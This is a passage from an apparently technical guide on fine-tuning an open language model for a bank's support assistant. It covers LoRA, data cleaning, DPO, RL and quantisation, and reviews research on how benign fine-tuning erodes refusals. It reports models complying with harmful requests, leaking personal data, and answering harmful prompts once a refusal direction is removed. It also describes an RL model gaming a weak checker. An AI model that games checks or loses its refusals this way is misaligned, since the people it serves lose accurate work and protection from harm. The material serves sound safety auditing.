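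LoRA saves less computation than memory. For a square matrix with $N$ rows, Thinking Machines counts $3N^2$ multiplications per token for full fine-tuning and $2N^2 + 6Nr$ for LoRA with rank $r$. With $N = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, LoRA needs about 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning. Most of these are unavoidable because the training signal still has to pass through the fixed weights.

### Choosing the settings

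A low rank is often enough. On a task that turned questions into database queries, Hu and colleagues got 73.4% accuracy at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. They did not expect this to hold for every task, and said a task in a new language would be a likely exception.

Thinking Machines offers a rough way to estimate how much capacity a dataset needs. Text typically carries about one bit of information per token, and earlier work found that networks can store about two bits per parameter. If the bank trains on 4,000 chats with 300 tokens of staff replies in each, it has 1.2 million tokens, which would need about 600,000 trained parameters. A rank-16 adapter on all the layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has more than 40 million. The bank has no reason to use a higher rank, and it should assume that the adapter has plenty of room to memorise account numbers.

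The deployer also chooses which layers to adapt with LoRA. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately and hold most of the weights. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention layers, and many later projects did the same. Thinking Machines found that training 0.25 billion parameters in the attention layers worked less well than training 0.24 billion in the feed-forward layers. Applying LoRA to all layers is the better default.

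The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights. It is usually the most important setting, according to Thinking Machines' *lora primer*. Training overshoots or becomes unstable if the rate is too high, and the model barely changes if it is too low. The company found that the best rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning.

A poorly chosen learning rate can make one method look worse than another. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), full fine-tuning scored 84.63% and LoRA 82.57% at labelling prompts as safe or unsafe, averaged over 15 runs each. The researchers had fixed both learning rates in advance. When they tried other rates, they found that LoRA's fixed rate scored 3.4 points below its best rate on the validation data, while the gap for full fine-tuning was 0.2 points. Much of the apparent advantage of full fine-tuning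 may therefore come from the choice of rate. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary LoRA with nine supposedly better variants. Once they had tuned each method's rate, all ten scored within 1–2% of one another. Fewer than 30% of the 64 earlier papers they examined had tuned the rate at all. Unless the bank wants a variant designed to preserve refusals, it can use ordinary LoRA and focus on trying four or five learning rates.

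It is less clear whether the learning rate needs retuning when the rank changes. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* describes the best rate as shifting whenever the adapter changes size, while Thinking Machines saw it change by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. Rechecking the rate takes little compute at the bank's scale.

An epoch is one pass through the training data. With more epochs, the model fits the examples more closely and eventually starts to memorise them. To detect this, the bank keeps some chats out of training as a validation set and measures the loss on them after each epoch. If the loss is 1.10, 0.98, 0.97 and then 1.05, the bank keeps the checkpoint from the third epoch. Because the bank chose that checkpoint for its validation score, the score will slightly overstate how well the model performs, so the bank needs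 a separate test set for the final measurement.

### Narrow formats and mismatched templates

Fine-tuning can damage a model's performance outside the task, and a validation set drawn from the same task won't show it. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen models on several datasets, including school science questions whose answers are a single letter. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 78% to 87% on the science questions. But models trained this way also gave single characters or other incoherent fragments in reply to unrelated questions that called for full sentences.

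The bank could cause the same fault if it trained its assistant to sort messages into "card", "fraud" and "fees" and then used it for conversation. It would do better to train a separate adapter for sorting, or to mix plenty of full replies into the training data.

Using the wrong chat template causes a different kind of bug. A chat model processes a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. The template turns the conversation into that sequence, adding special markers where each turn begins and ends. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives the example of two chat models that were both built from Mistral-7B but use different markers. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

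Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, measured the effect of such a mismatch. They trained Meta's Llama 2-Chat on school mathematics with one template, and it solved 34.0% of the test problems with that template but only 6.1% with a plainer one. The original model had solved 15.3% with the plainer template, so a deployer who used that template by mistake would have concluded that training had made the model worse.

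Smaller mistakes also do harm. The template and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may each add a start-of-text marker, so the marker appears twice. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, the model may continue the customer's message instead of replying. These mistakes may not produce an error message, so the bank should print a few complete training sequences and compare them with sequences from the live system.

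### Preparing the bank's data

The model will imitate whatever the transcripts contain, including staff mistakes, so the bank starts by selecting chats in which the customer got a correct answer. Old transcripts also mention outdated fees. Where a reply depends on a fee, the bank rewrites the reply to match the current help page and includes that page in the example.

The bank also has to decide whether to remove names, addresses and account numbers from its training data. Choudhari and Singh studied a very similar case in *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They fine-tuned open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real message pairs from customer support for bookings. They trained each model in three ways: with personal data removed, with it left in, and with it left in but the speakers' roles swapped.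 They then gave the models harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public test, and philosophical questions unrelated to bookings.

Before training, the models strongly refused 42.6% of the harmful requests on average. After training, this fell to single digits, with the largest drop when the training data included personal details. Models trained on those details also gave harmful answers that leaked personal data at rates of 10% or more. When asked the philosophical questions, the fine-tuned models often returned to the subject of bookings, and some of those trained on personal data inserted irrelevant identifiers into their answers. Swapping the roles reduced the leaks somewhat but did not reliably restore the refusals.

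These models were small and had a low refusal rate to begin with, so a larger model might hold up better. But the bank's model is just as small, and its task is almost the same. Choudhari and Singh conclude that removing personal data is a safety measure as well as a legal duty. Their results support that but also suggest that removal alone won't preserve refusals.

The bank has to remove personal data from both sides of each chat. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that models can memorise personal data that appears only in the inputs, which here are the customers' messages. Automatic tools catch most personal data. OpenAI (2026) reports that its Privacy Filter, a model that marks personal data in text, found 98.1% of it in a corrected version of a public benchmark. At that rate, the filter would miss 380 of every 20,000 identifiers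 in the bank's transcripts. OpenAI also found that fine-tuning the filter on a little labelled data from the user's own field improved it considerably. The bank can also search for known account numbers, and staff can read a sample of the remaining text.

Deleting personal details can leave broken sentences for the model to copy. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) instead has a language model rewrite the text, replacing real numbers with invented ones, but this method also missed some personal data. Fine-tuning on clean data does not reliably remove what the starting model had already memorised. In *Decomposed Trust* (2025), fine-tuning had no consistent effect on leaks of earlier training data and sometimes increased them.

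Duplicates make memorisation more likely. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the number of times a personal detail occurs affects whether a model memorises it during fine-tuning. A customer who contacted the bank eleven times about one dispute is therefore at more risk than one who wrote once. An average leak rate can hide the higher risk to a few such customers. Duplicates also distort what the model learns, for example if a third of the transcripts are the same password reset. The bank should remove exact copies, then look for near copies that share long runs of words.

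Finally, the bank removes any training example that overlaps with its test questions, including those in the public tests it plans to run. A random split could put one chat about a dispute in the training set and another about the same dispute in the test set, letting the model score well by remembering the answer. It is safer to keep each customer's chats in the same set and to test on a later period, such as training on chats up to June and testing on chats from July onwards.

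### Preference training

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same message, with a mark showing which one a person preferred. It suits qualities that staff recognise more easily than they can write, such as an apology that doesn't sound grovelling. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version, the program reduces

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

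Here $x$ is the customer's message, $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ is the rejected one. The model's probability of giving an answer is $p_0$ before this training and $p_\theta$ during it. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting behaviour. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one.

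DPO takes more computation per example than supervised fine-tuning, because the program processes two answers and compares each with the starting model. Paying people to judge the pairs usually costs more than the computation. DPO's typical fault is that the model learns whatever the preferred answers have in common. If the bank's raters don't check the fees, they may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, and the assistant will become more confident but not more accurate.

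DPO can also reduce leaks after fine-tuning. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* compares four remedies and finds that DPO is one of those that more consistently balance privacy and usefulness. Differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence the weights, sometimes reduced leaks further, but it was unstable and tended to make the model less useful.

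### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

When software can check the answers, the bank needs only that software and a set of problems, not examples of good answers. Calculating the charge for repaying a mortgage early is a suitable task because there is one correct figure and many ways to get it wrong.

The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In its mathematics experiments, Thinking Machines subtracted each group's average score from the individual scores. If 8 of 32 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 32 fail, every attempt counts zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore works only on problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

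LoRA matched full fine-tuning in these experiments even at rank 1. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information each attempt provides, roughly one bit for right or wrong. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, or about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model had 3 million parameters. The evidence comes from math problems, so the result may not carry over to every task. Generating the attempts takes most of the computation.

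The common fault is that the model learns to pass the checker without doing the task. If the bank's checker only checks that the right figure appears somewhere in the reply, an answer that lists five different charges can pass. The checker should require one final figure, and staff should read some of the highest-scoring answers.

### Merging and compressing weights

Merging combines models without further training. In the simplest version, the deployer averages the matching weights of two models fine-tuned from the same starting model:

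$$W_{\text{merged}} = \lambda W_1 + (1-\lambda) W_2,$$

where $\lambda$ is the share given to the first model. The bank might merge its card assistant with its mortgage assistant to avoid running both. This takes minutes and needs no data, but the two sets of changes can interfere with each other, and the merged model may do both jobs worse. It is a new checkpoint, and the tests of the two originals don't cover it.

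Compression makes a model cheaper to run. The usual method, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits. The bank's model takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, but at 4 bits the program has to round each weight to the nearest of only 16 values available in its block. A particular skill, such as arithmetic or a less common language, may get noticeably worse even when the average score hardly changes.

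Quantisation can also reduce the hardware needed for training. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* notes that using LoRA on top of 4-bit weights makes it possible to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor. The original weights stay compressed while the adapter keeps its full precision.

If the bank then adds the adapter to the weights and compresses the result, the assistant could lose some of what it learned about fraud reports, even though the uncompressed version passed every test. Suppose neighbouring values in the compressed file are 0.013 apart and training moved a weight by 0.003. More than three times out of four, that weight will round to the same value it would have without the training, which erases the change.

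## How harmless fine-tuning changes safety behaviour

The bank's training chats are polite, accurate and limited to harmless topics such as card fees. The assistant trained on them may still refuse fewer harmful requests than the starting model did, as happened with Choudhari and Singh's booking-support models. Researchers first measured this safety drift in 2023 and have since found it in many open models. Its size varies enormously between models and datasets, and theories about its cause describe drift better than they predict it.

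### The 2023 experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its API. Much of the paper is about deliberate attacks, but the researchers also fine-tuned both models on popular public datasets, as a well-meaning deployer might. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with helpful answers. LLaVA-Instruct, which they used only with Llama, is used to teach a language model to discuss images. They trained for one epoch, and for Llama they used the officially recommended settings.

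They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, taken from the makers' own lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, with 5 being the most harmful. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
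| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Each model's starting figures differ slightly between datasets because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which the researchers kept the same before and after training.

These results were surprising because a single pass through harmless data undid part of the safety training that Meta and OpenAI had put great effort into. OpenAI screened customers' training data for harmful content, which is the usual defence, but screening can't catch a dataset that contains none. Qi and colleagues give the example of a school chatbot whose developer trusts the maker's safety training and doesn't notice that fine-tuning has weakened it.

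Higher learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples behind each weight update) generally made the drift worse, but extra epochs did not necessarily do so. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were more vulnerable than other categories in every harmless fine-tuning case the researchers examined. A bank would worry most about fraud, and an average over 11 categories would partly hide the damage there.

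The paper suggested two possible causes without deciding between them. One was catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites older behaviour. The other was a built-in conflict between training a model to be helpful and training it to decline.

### How drift varies with the model and the data

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) present SafeTune, a software library from the company Lexsi Labs, in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*. To demonstrate it, they fine-tuned four open models of 3.2 to 8 billion parameters, using the same recipe each time, with one epoch of LoRA. They trained all four on mathematics, code and Dolly, and the two Llama models also on medical and legal data, for a total of 16 pairs of model and domain.

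Their main measure is an average refusal rate over seven public tests:

$$\overline{RR} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{b=1}^{7} RR_b,$$

where $RR_b$ is the refusal rate on test $b$. All seven terms come from requests that a model should refuse. One of the tests, OR-Bench, also includes harmless questions that merely sound alarming. The researchers report refusals of those questions separately, so they do not raise the average. They also measured what each model could do.

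The table shows how many percentage points the average changed after fine-tuning.

| Starting model | Average before | Mathematics | Code | Dolly | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

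Fifteen of the 16 adapted models scored below their starting models. One of those drops, Qwen's 0.3 points after training on code, is too small to mean much, but eleven models lost more than 15 points. Training on mathematics did little harm to any model, while training on Dolly's broad mix of instructions lowered every model's score by between 26 and 44 points. Training on code hardly affected Qwen but left the smaller Llama with an average refusal rate of 13.6%, a result that a team would have had no reason to expect from Qwen's.

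Each figure comes from a single training run, so a gap of three points could be noise, though a gap of sixty almost certainly isn't. Longer training, full fine-tuning or a different LoRA rank might change the pattern. The tests also don't cover attacks spread over several messages.

Averaging hides large differences between the tests. After medical training, Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench, although both are standard sets of harmful requests. Its average across all seven tests was 56.5%. A deployer who ran only one of these two tests would conclude that the model refuses either most harmful requests or fewer than a quarter of them, depending on the test.

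General tests can also miss the harm that matters most in a particular business. In a case study close to the bank's situation, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell from 91.5% to 87.5%, and its score for decision quality rose from 0.341 to 0.524. On adversarial prompts about fair lending, however, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero. The share of answers that justified a decision by a protected attribute, such as sex or religion, rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The starting model was already bad at this and fine-tuning made it worse, but a bank that checked only general refusals would have missed both problems.

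### Released medical and legal models

SafeTune's adapted models came from one simple recipe, but hospitals and law firms download models made by many teams with their own data and methods. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 models, including widely used medical and legal fine-tunes, the models they were built from, and versions the researchers adapted themselves under controlled conditions. The researchers tested these on general safety benchmarks and on medical and legal ones. They found large changes in safety after fine-tuning, with many models improving on some tests and getting worse on others.

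These results are more mixed than SafeTune's nearly uniform decline. The difference may arise partly because some teams include safety examples in their training data, and partly because SafeTune's headline figure combines seven tests, so a gain on one can cancel a loss on another. Both studies conclude that a starting model's safety scores are a poor substitute for testing the adapted model. Khan and colleagues raise this point against governance practices that rely on evaluations of the starting model alone.

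*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing released medical models with the models they were built from. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its starting models, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. The result for MedGemma depended on its size. Medical fine-tuning therefore need not weaken safety, but the comparison doesn't isolate what made UltraMedical safer.

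A hospital that tests only a fine-tuned model's medical knowledge can miss a decline in its safety. Seth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its score on MedMCQA, a test of medical exam questions, fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%.

### Drift in other languages

The results so far come from tests in English. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, generated 1,000 harmless requests with answers and translated them into eight more languages, including Chinese, Hindi, Irish and Portuguese. They fine-tuned six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on one language at a time. Repeated runs and extra settings brought the total to 357 models, including the six starting models. They measured compliance,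 the share of 440 harmful requests that a model went along with, in English and in the training language. Native speakers corrected the translated requests.

The smallest Gemma, with 1 billion parameters, complied with 30.2% of the English requests before fine-tuning. That rose to 65.5% after fine-tuning in English, 72.0% after Portuguese and 76.8% after Hindi. These runs used a strong LoRA correction, with $\alpha/r$ set to 8. With $\alpha/r$ set to 2, compliance rose only to between 37% and 45%.

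The 4-billion-parameter Gemma is a clearer example of why testing in English isn't enough. The version trained in English complied with about as many harmful requests in English as the starting model, but the version trained in Portuguese complied with four times as many in Portuguese as the starting model had. In two-thirds of the cases, compliance rose more, in relative terms, when a model was trained and tested in another language than when the same model was trained and tested in English.

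Compliance sometimes fell. The smallest Qwen's compliance in English dropped from 83.2% to 36.5% after training in Hindi, but it also began answering fewer harmless requests, so it had probably become less capable rather than safer. The study is also limited because all six models are small and 17% of a sample of the Irish training translations were inaccurate. In addition, the researchers had to translate most non-English answers into English before an automated judge could score them.

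Harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour even in languages left out of the training data. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) trained Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese, repeating the training with three random seeds. The share of Korean answers to harmful prompts that an automated judge flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, while the change in English was too small to detect. When the researchers removed all the Korean examples from the training data, the Korean rate still rose to about 18%. Refusals in Swahili, which was never in the data, fell by 9 points. Native Korean speakers who read some of the answers confirmed the rise in Korean, though they put it at about 40% to 75% of the judge's figure.

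The bank therefore has to test every language its customers write in, including those missing from its chats.

### Whether the model is simply getting worse

Fine-tuning can damage a model in general, and drift in its refusals could be part of that damage. Nikkumbh and colleagues had reason to suspect this, because their training lowered the model's score on ordinary requests from 6.32 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale.

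Fine-tuning the same model to summarise news articles in one sentence made it much better at the task, by 8.2 points on a measure of overlap with reference summaries, but the flagged rate in Korean still rose by 4.5 points. The model's score on general requests also fell, so this test doesn't fully separate the rise from a loss of general quality. Applying only a quarter of the original weight change raised the flagged rate by 4.0 points with no detectable loss of general quality. However, that rise was no longer clear after accounting for the judge's tendency to flag more of the adapted model's harmless answers.

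The most informative test changed the weights in every part of the model by the same amount as fine-tuning had, but in random directions. In two trials, the flagged rate in Korean rose by 0.3 points once and fell by 0.3 points once, whereas the fine-tuning run of the same size had raised it by 14.1 points. The effect therefore depends heavily on the direction in which training moves the weights, and the distance alone explains very little of it.

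Hawkins and colleagues also found no consistent link between ability and safety. Compliance rose in both the smallest Gemma and the smallest Llama, but general knowledge rose in the Gemma and fell in the Llama. Fine-tuning can damage a model's general ability, as it did with the smallest Qwen, but that can't explain most of these results.

### Refusal in the model's internal activity

As a model processes a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations for harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

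$$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[h_\ell(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[h_\ell(x)],$$

where $h_\ell(x)$ is the list that layer $\ell$ produces at the last token of request $x$. The result $v_\ell$ is a direction that separates the two kinds of request. Refusal can depend on a single direction of this kind or, in other work that Hawkins and colleagues cite, on a small set of them. In a small demonstration by Seth and colleagues, a model with half a billion parameters refused four out of four harmful prompts. With one direction removed from its activations, it refused none.

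If refusal depends on so little, ordinary training could easily disturb it. Hawkins and colleagues tested whether models drift most when their safety direction moves furthest, and found that they do not. In both Llama models, the smallest movements went with the largest rises in compliance. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen models, small movements went with more refusals. The smallest Gemma and Qwen models showed no consistent pattern. English training moved the direction furthest in five of the six models, yet the English-trained versions of those models often stayed closest to their original level of compliance.

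*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) offers one possible reason. It argues that a model's activations still separate harmful requests from harmless ones after harmless fine-tuning, but that the fine-tuning changes a set of late feed-forward layers that turn this separation into a refusal. If so, the adapted model's activations would still mark a request for a cloned card as harmful, but the model would answer it anyway. Seth and colleagues' diagnosis of their credit-risk assistant also pointed mainly to later layers, which is consistent with this explanation but is evidence from only one model.

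The same paper tests a popular explanation that the damage comes from a few unusual training examples, whose effect on the weights directly opposes that of safety training. Such examples can cause a collapse in safety behaviour, but the researchers found comparable damage without them, so the bank can't rely on finding and deleting a handful of bad chats.

### Gradual movement toward unsafe weights

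*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows a model's weights during training, whereas most studies compare the model before and after. The researchers trained one copy of the starting model to be safer and another on harmful answers. Subtracting the original weights $\theta_0$ from each copy's weights gave them a safety direction and a danger direction. To test these directions, they moved a model's weights along each one. The model's safety fell steadily along the danger direction and rose along the safety direction.

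They then fine-tuned an ordinary copy on harmless data and measured how far it had moved toward danger at each step $t$:

$$p_{\text{danger}}(t) = \left\langle \theta_t - \theta_0,\ \frac{V_{\text{danger}}}{\lVert V_{\text{danger}}\rVert} \right\rangle.$$

The angle brackets measure how much of the total weight change lies along the danger direction. This number rose throughout Qwen3-8B's training on 5,000 Dolly examples, while movement along the safety direction stayed near zero.

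The weights moved quickly at first, from 0 to about 6 units along the danger direction, but the model's safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, yet the score dropped below 1. The model seems to have stayed mostly safe up to a certain amount of drift and then failed quickly. If the bank tests a checkpoint halfway through training and finds its refusals mostly intact, the final checkpoint could still be much worse.

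### The geometric account

Training on an unrelated task can change a model's safety behaviour, even though only a few of the billions of directions in which its weights can move affect safety. If 1,000 directions out of 8 billion matter, a random change to the weights would put, on average, one eight-millionth of its squared length into them. This tiny share is consistent with what happened when Nikkumbh and colleagues changed the weights at random, but it makes the effect of real training harder to explain.

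Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose that training starts out harmless and then bends toward the sensitive directions. They describe the loss of a safety behaviour after a small weight change $\Delta\theta$ as

$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta.$$

The matrix $F$, called the Fisher information, measures how strongly the model's answers to safety-related requests change when the weights move in each direction. A small step changes the answers a lot in a few directions but hardly at all in most.

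Training moves the weights against the gradient $g$, the direction in which the error on the new task rises fastest. This direction changes as the weights move. After a short training time $t$, the total movement is approximately

$$\theta(t)-\theta^* \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the starting model. The first term is the initial course, which may be at right angles to every sensitive direction. The second term is the bend. If the bend points partly into the sensitive directions, movement there grows with $t^2$. Because the damage depends on the square of that movement, it grows with $t^4$. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, so a model could look fine for a while and then seem to fail suddenly.

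The proof holds only early in training and only if three conditions are met: safety must depend on a few steep directions, training must start almost at right angles to them, and the bend must lead into them. The paper calls the resulting damage inevitable, but the bank doesn't know whether its chats meet the third condition. Springer and colleagues say calculating the bend still takes too much computation. SafeTune's mathematics results also show that some harmless datasets do little damage in an epoch.

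Wang, Zhang and colleagues' measurements only partly support the theory. The safety score fell slowly and then fast, as the theory predicts. But the weights moved quickly toward danger at first and then slowed down, whereas the theory predicts that movement into sensitive directions speeds up. The two papers define their directions differently, so this doesn't clearly refute the theory. Springer and colleagues' own experiments confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, but they didn't directly test the fourth-power law.

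### Learning to answer what the model used to refuse

Other research looks at how the training examples change the model's behaviour. Suppose the bank's starting model refuses too often, and won't answer a worried customer who asks how criminals copy cards. The bank adds several hundred such questions to the training data, with sensible answers about how customers can protect themselves. The content is harmless, but every example trains the model to answer where it would have refused. The model might learn only that questions about card safety are fine to answer, or it might become less likely to refuse requests in general.

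In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested when training a model to answer harmless requests also weakens its refusal of harmful ones. They altered harmless requests so that a model tended to refuse them, then paired them with the original harmless answers. Training on these pairs weakened refusals in general only when the model initially refused a large share of the altered requests and there was no simple pattern in them that it could learn to ignore instead.

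One pair of runs on Llama 3.1 8B shows how much the second condition matters. Before training, the model refused 94% of the requests in one training set and 91% in the other. After training on the first set, where the feature that triggered refusals was easy to discount, the model failed to refuse 5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. After training on the second, where the feature was not easy to discount, it failed to refuse 69%. Each figure comes from one run, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

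This explains why harmless data can sometimes do as much damage as harmful data. It does less to explain drift after training on Dolly, because a model probably refuses few of Dolly's everyday requests to begin with. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage, while SafeTune's models lost at least 26 points after training on Dolly. The two projects used different tests and settings, and nobody has reconciled the results.

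### Whether safety has its own place in the weights

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a separate region of safety directions in five Llama and Qwen models and didn't find one. If there were such a region, a deployer might be able to keep it fixed and train everything else freely.

The researchers identified the main directions of the weight changes that had turned a pretrained model into one that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the finished model on either mathematics or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new weight change that lay along those directions. Compared with using random directions, this made the mathematics model better at mathematics and the harmful model more harmful. This suggests that the directions are not specific to safety. If they were, they should have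 mattered more for the harmful training than for the mathematics.

The researchers then trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers and removed the part of the resulting change that lay along the same directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematical ability. Directions taken from training purely on safety isolated safety no better. Harmful and harmless requests also overlapped in the models' activations.

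This result is hard to reconcile with the idea of a self-contained safety component. It also means that repair methods which protect a supposed safety region may restrict what the model can learn. It doesn't refute the finding that refusal can depend on one direction, since that direction may also affect other behaviour and refusal is only part of safety. It doesn't refute the geometric account either, because the few directions to which safety is sensitive on that account could also affect other behaviour. Ponkshe and colleagues looked only for regions that simple linear methods can find, in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so a more complicated separation remains possible.

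### What a deployer can forecast

The bank wants to know before training whether its chats will make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The subject of the data predicts this poorly, as the code results show, and a filter for harmful content would flag none of the chats.

Safety offset learning suggests a check that takes little compute. The bank can give its training requests to the starting model and count the refusals. A high count is a warning, particularly if the bank has added many questions to correct over-refusal. But the count alone can't predict the later damage. Across nine versions of Wang, Hu and colleagues' experiment, the initial refusal rate had almost no relation to it (a rank correlation of 0.10), because the damage depended so much on whether the model could take a shortcut. A low count doesn't show that the data is safe either, if everyday instructions like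 Dolly's can cause drift.

The most direct attempt at prediction comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues, who give each training example a risk score before the main training begins. They calculate the weight change that one training step on example $z$ would cause in each part $m$ of the model, and compare it with the danger and safety directions:

$$\text{risk}(z)=\sum_m \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z)\rVert},\ \hat V_{\text{danger},m}-\hat V_{\text{safety},m}\right\rangle.$$

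Here $\hat V$ is a direction scaled to length one. Dividing by the size of the change keeps short replies from scoring high just because they produce larger updates. In the reported experiments, the scores tracked the damage across three models and two datasets, and carried over between model families, sizes and training methods.

That makes the score a real forecast, but finding the danger direction requires training a deliberately unsafe copy of a model. The score also only ranks examples against one another. The bank could use it to choose the safer half of its chats, but not to tell whether its refusal rate will fall by 3 points or 30.

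Springer and colleagues propose an overlap score, which measures how much of a model's weight change lies in safety-sensitive directions. They present it as a way to assess risk in advance, but calculating it requires the weight change, so the bank would have to train the model first. The score could then serve as a warning before any safety tests. It separated most of the damaging datasets from the benign ones in full fine-tuning, but showed no clear relation to harm with LoRA, which the bank uses. Two of the datasets that the researchers call "seemingly benign" consist of bad medical advice and risky financial advice, which are easier to flag than ordinary customer chats.

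The other accounts only describe drift after it has happened. Researchers can measure the movement of the safety direction only in a finished model, and the same movement can accompany more compliance in a Llama model and less in a Qwen model. The late-layer account helps locate damage in a model already found to be unsafe. The fourth-power law gives a reason to be careful with long training runs but no numerical estimate for a particular dataset.

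Random variation between training runs also limits any forecast. The three training runs by Nikkumbh and colleagues used the same data and settings, but their flagged rates in Korean were 19.2%, 15.5% and 18.9%. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, work done for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) argue that a reliable estimate requires fine-tuning the model several times, and generating and scoring its answers several times. If the bank trains three versions and releases the one that handles card disputes best, it needs safety results for that version, because the average of the three could hide a bad result.

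## Keeping and restoring safeguards

The bank can't forecast how far its chats will weaken the model's refusals, but it can limit the damage during training or try to repair it afterwards. Researchers have published more than thirty methods for this. Seth and colleagues sort them into four families:

| Family | When it acts | What the deployer needs | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints during fine-tuning | while the model trains | the starting model and the training data | a new checkpoint, after hours of training |
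| Edits to finished weights | after training | the adapted model and reference models to compare it with | a new checkpoint, in seconds |
| Training against harmful content (unlearning) | after training | the adapted model, examples of harm, and examples of behaviour to keep | a new checkpoint, after more training |
| Steering | while the model runs | access to the model's activations, and sample requests | no new checkpoint |

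The choice often depends on what the deployer has. A hospital that downloads someone else's medical fine-tune usually lacks the training data, so it can't rerun the training with constraints. The bank trained its own model and can use any of the four. Seth and colleagues suggest that a deployer who controls the training should start with constraints, and one with only a finished checkpoint should try a quick edit before anything slower. They based this advice entirely on models they fine-tuned themselves, so it may not hold for a downloaded model with an unknown history.

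### Choosing the training data

Before using any of these methods, the bank can choose its training chats more carefully. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) selects examples that improve the model's performance on the task while changing its other behaviour as little as possible. To use it, the bank supplies a large pool of candidate examples, a small set of very good examples of the task, and a reference set of prompts that the model should keep answering as before.

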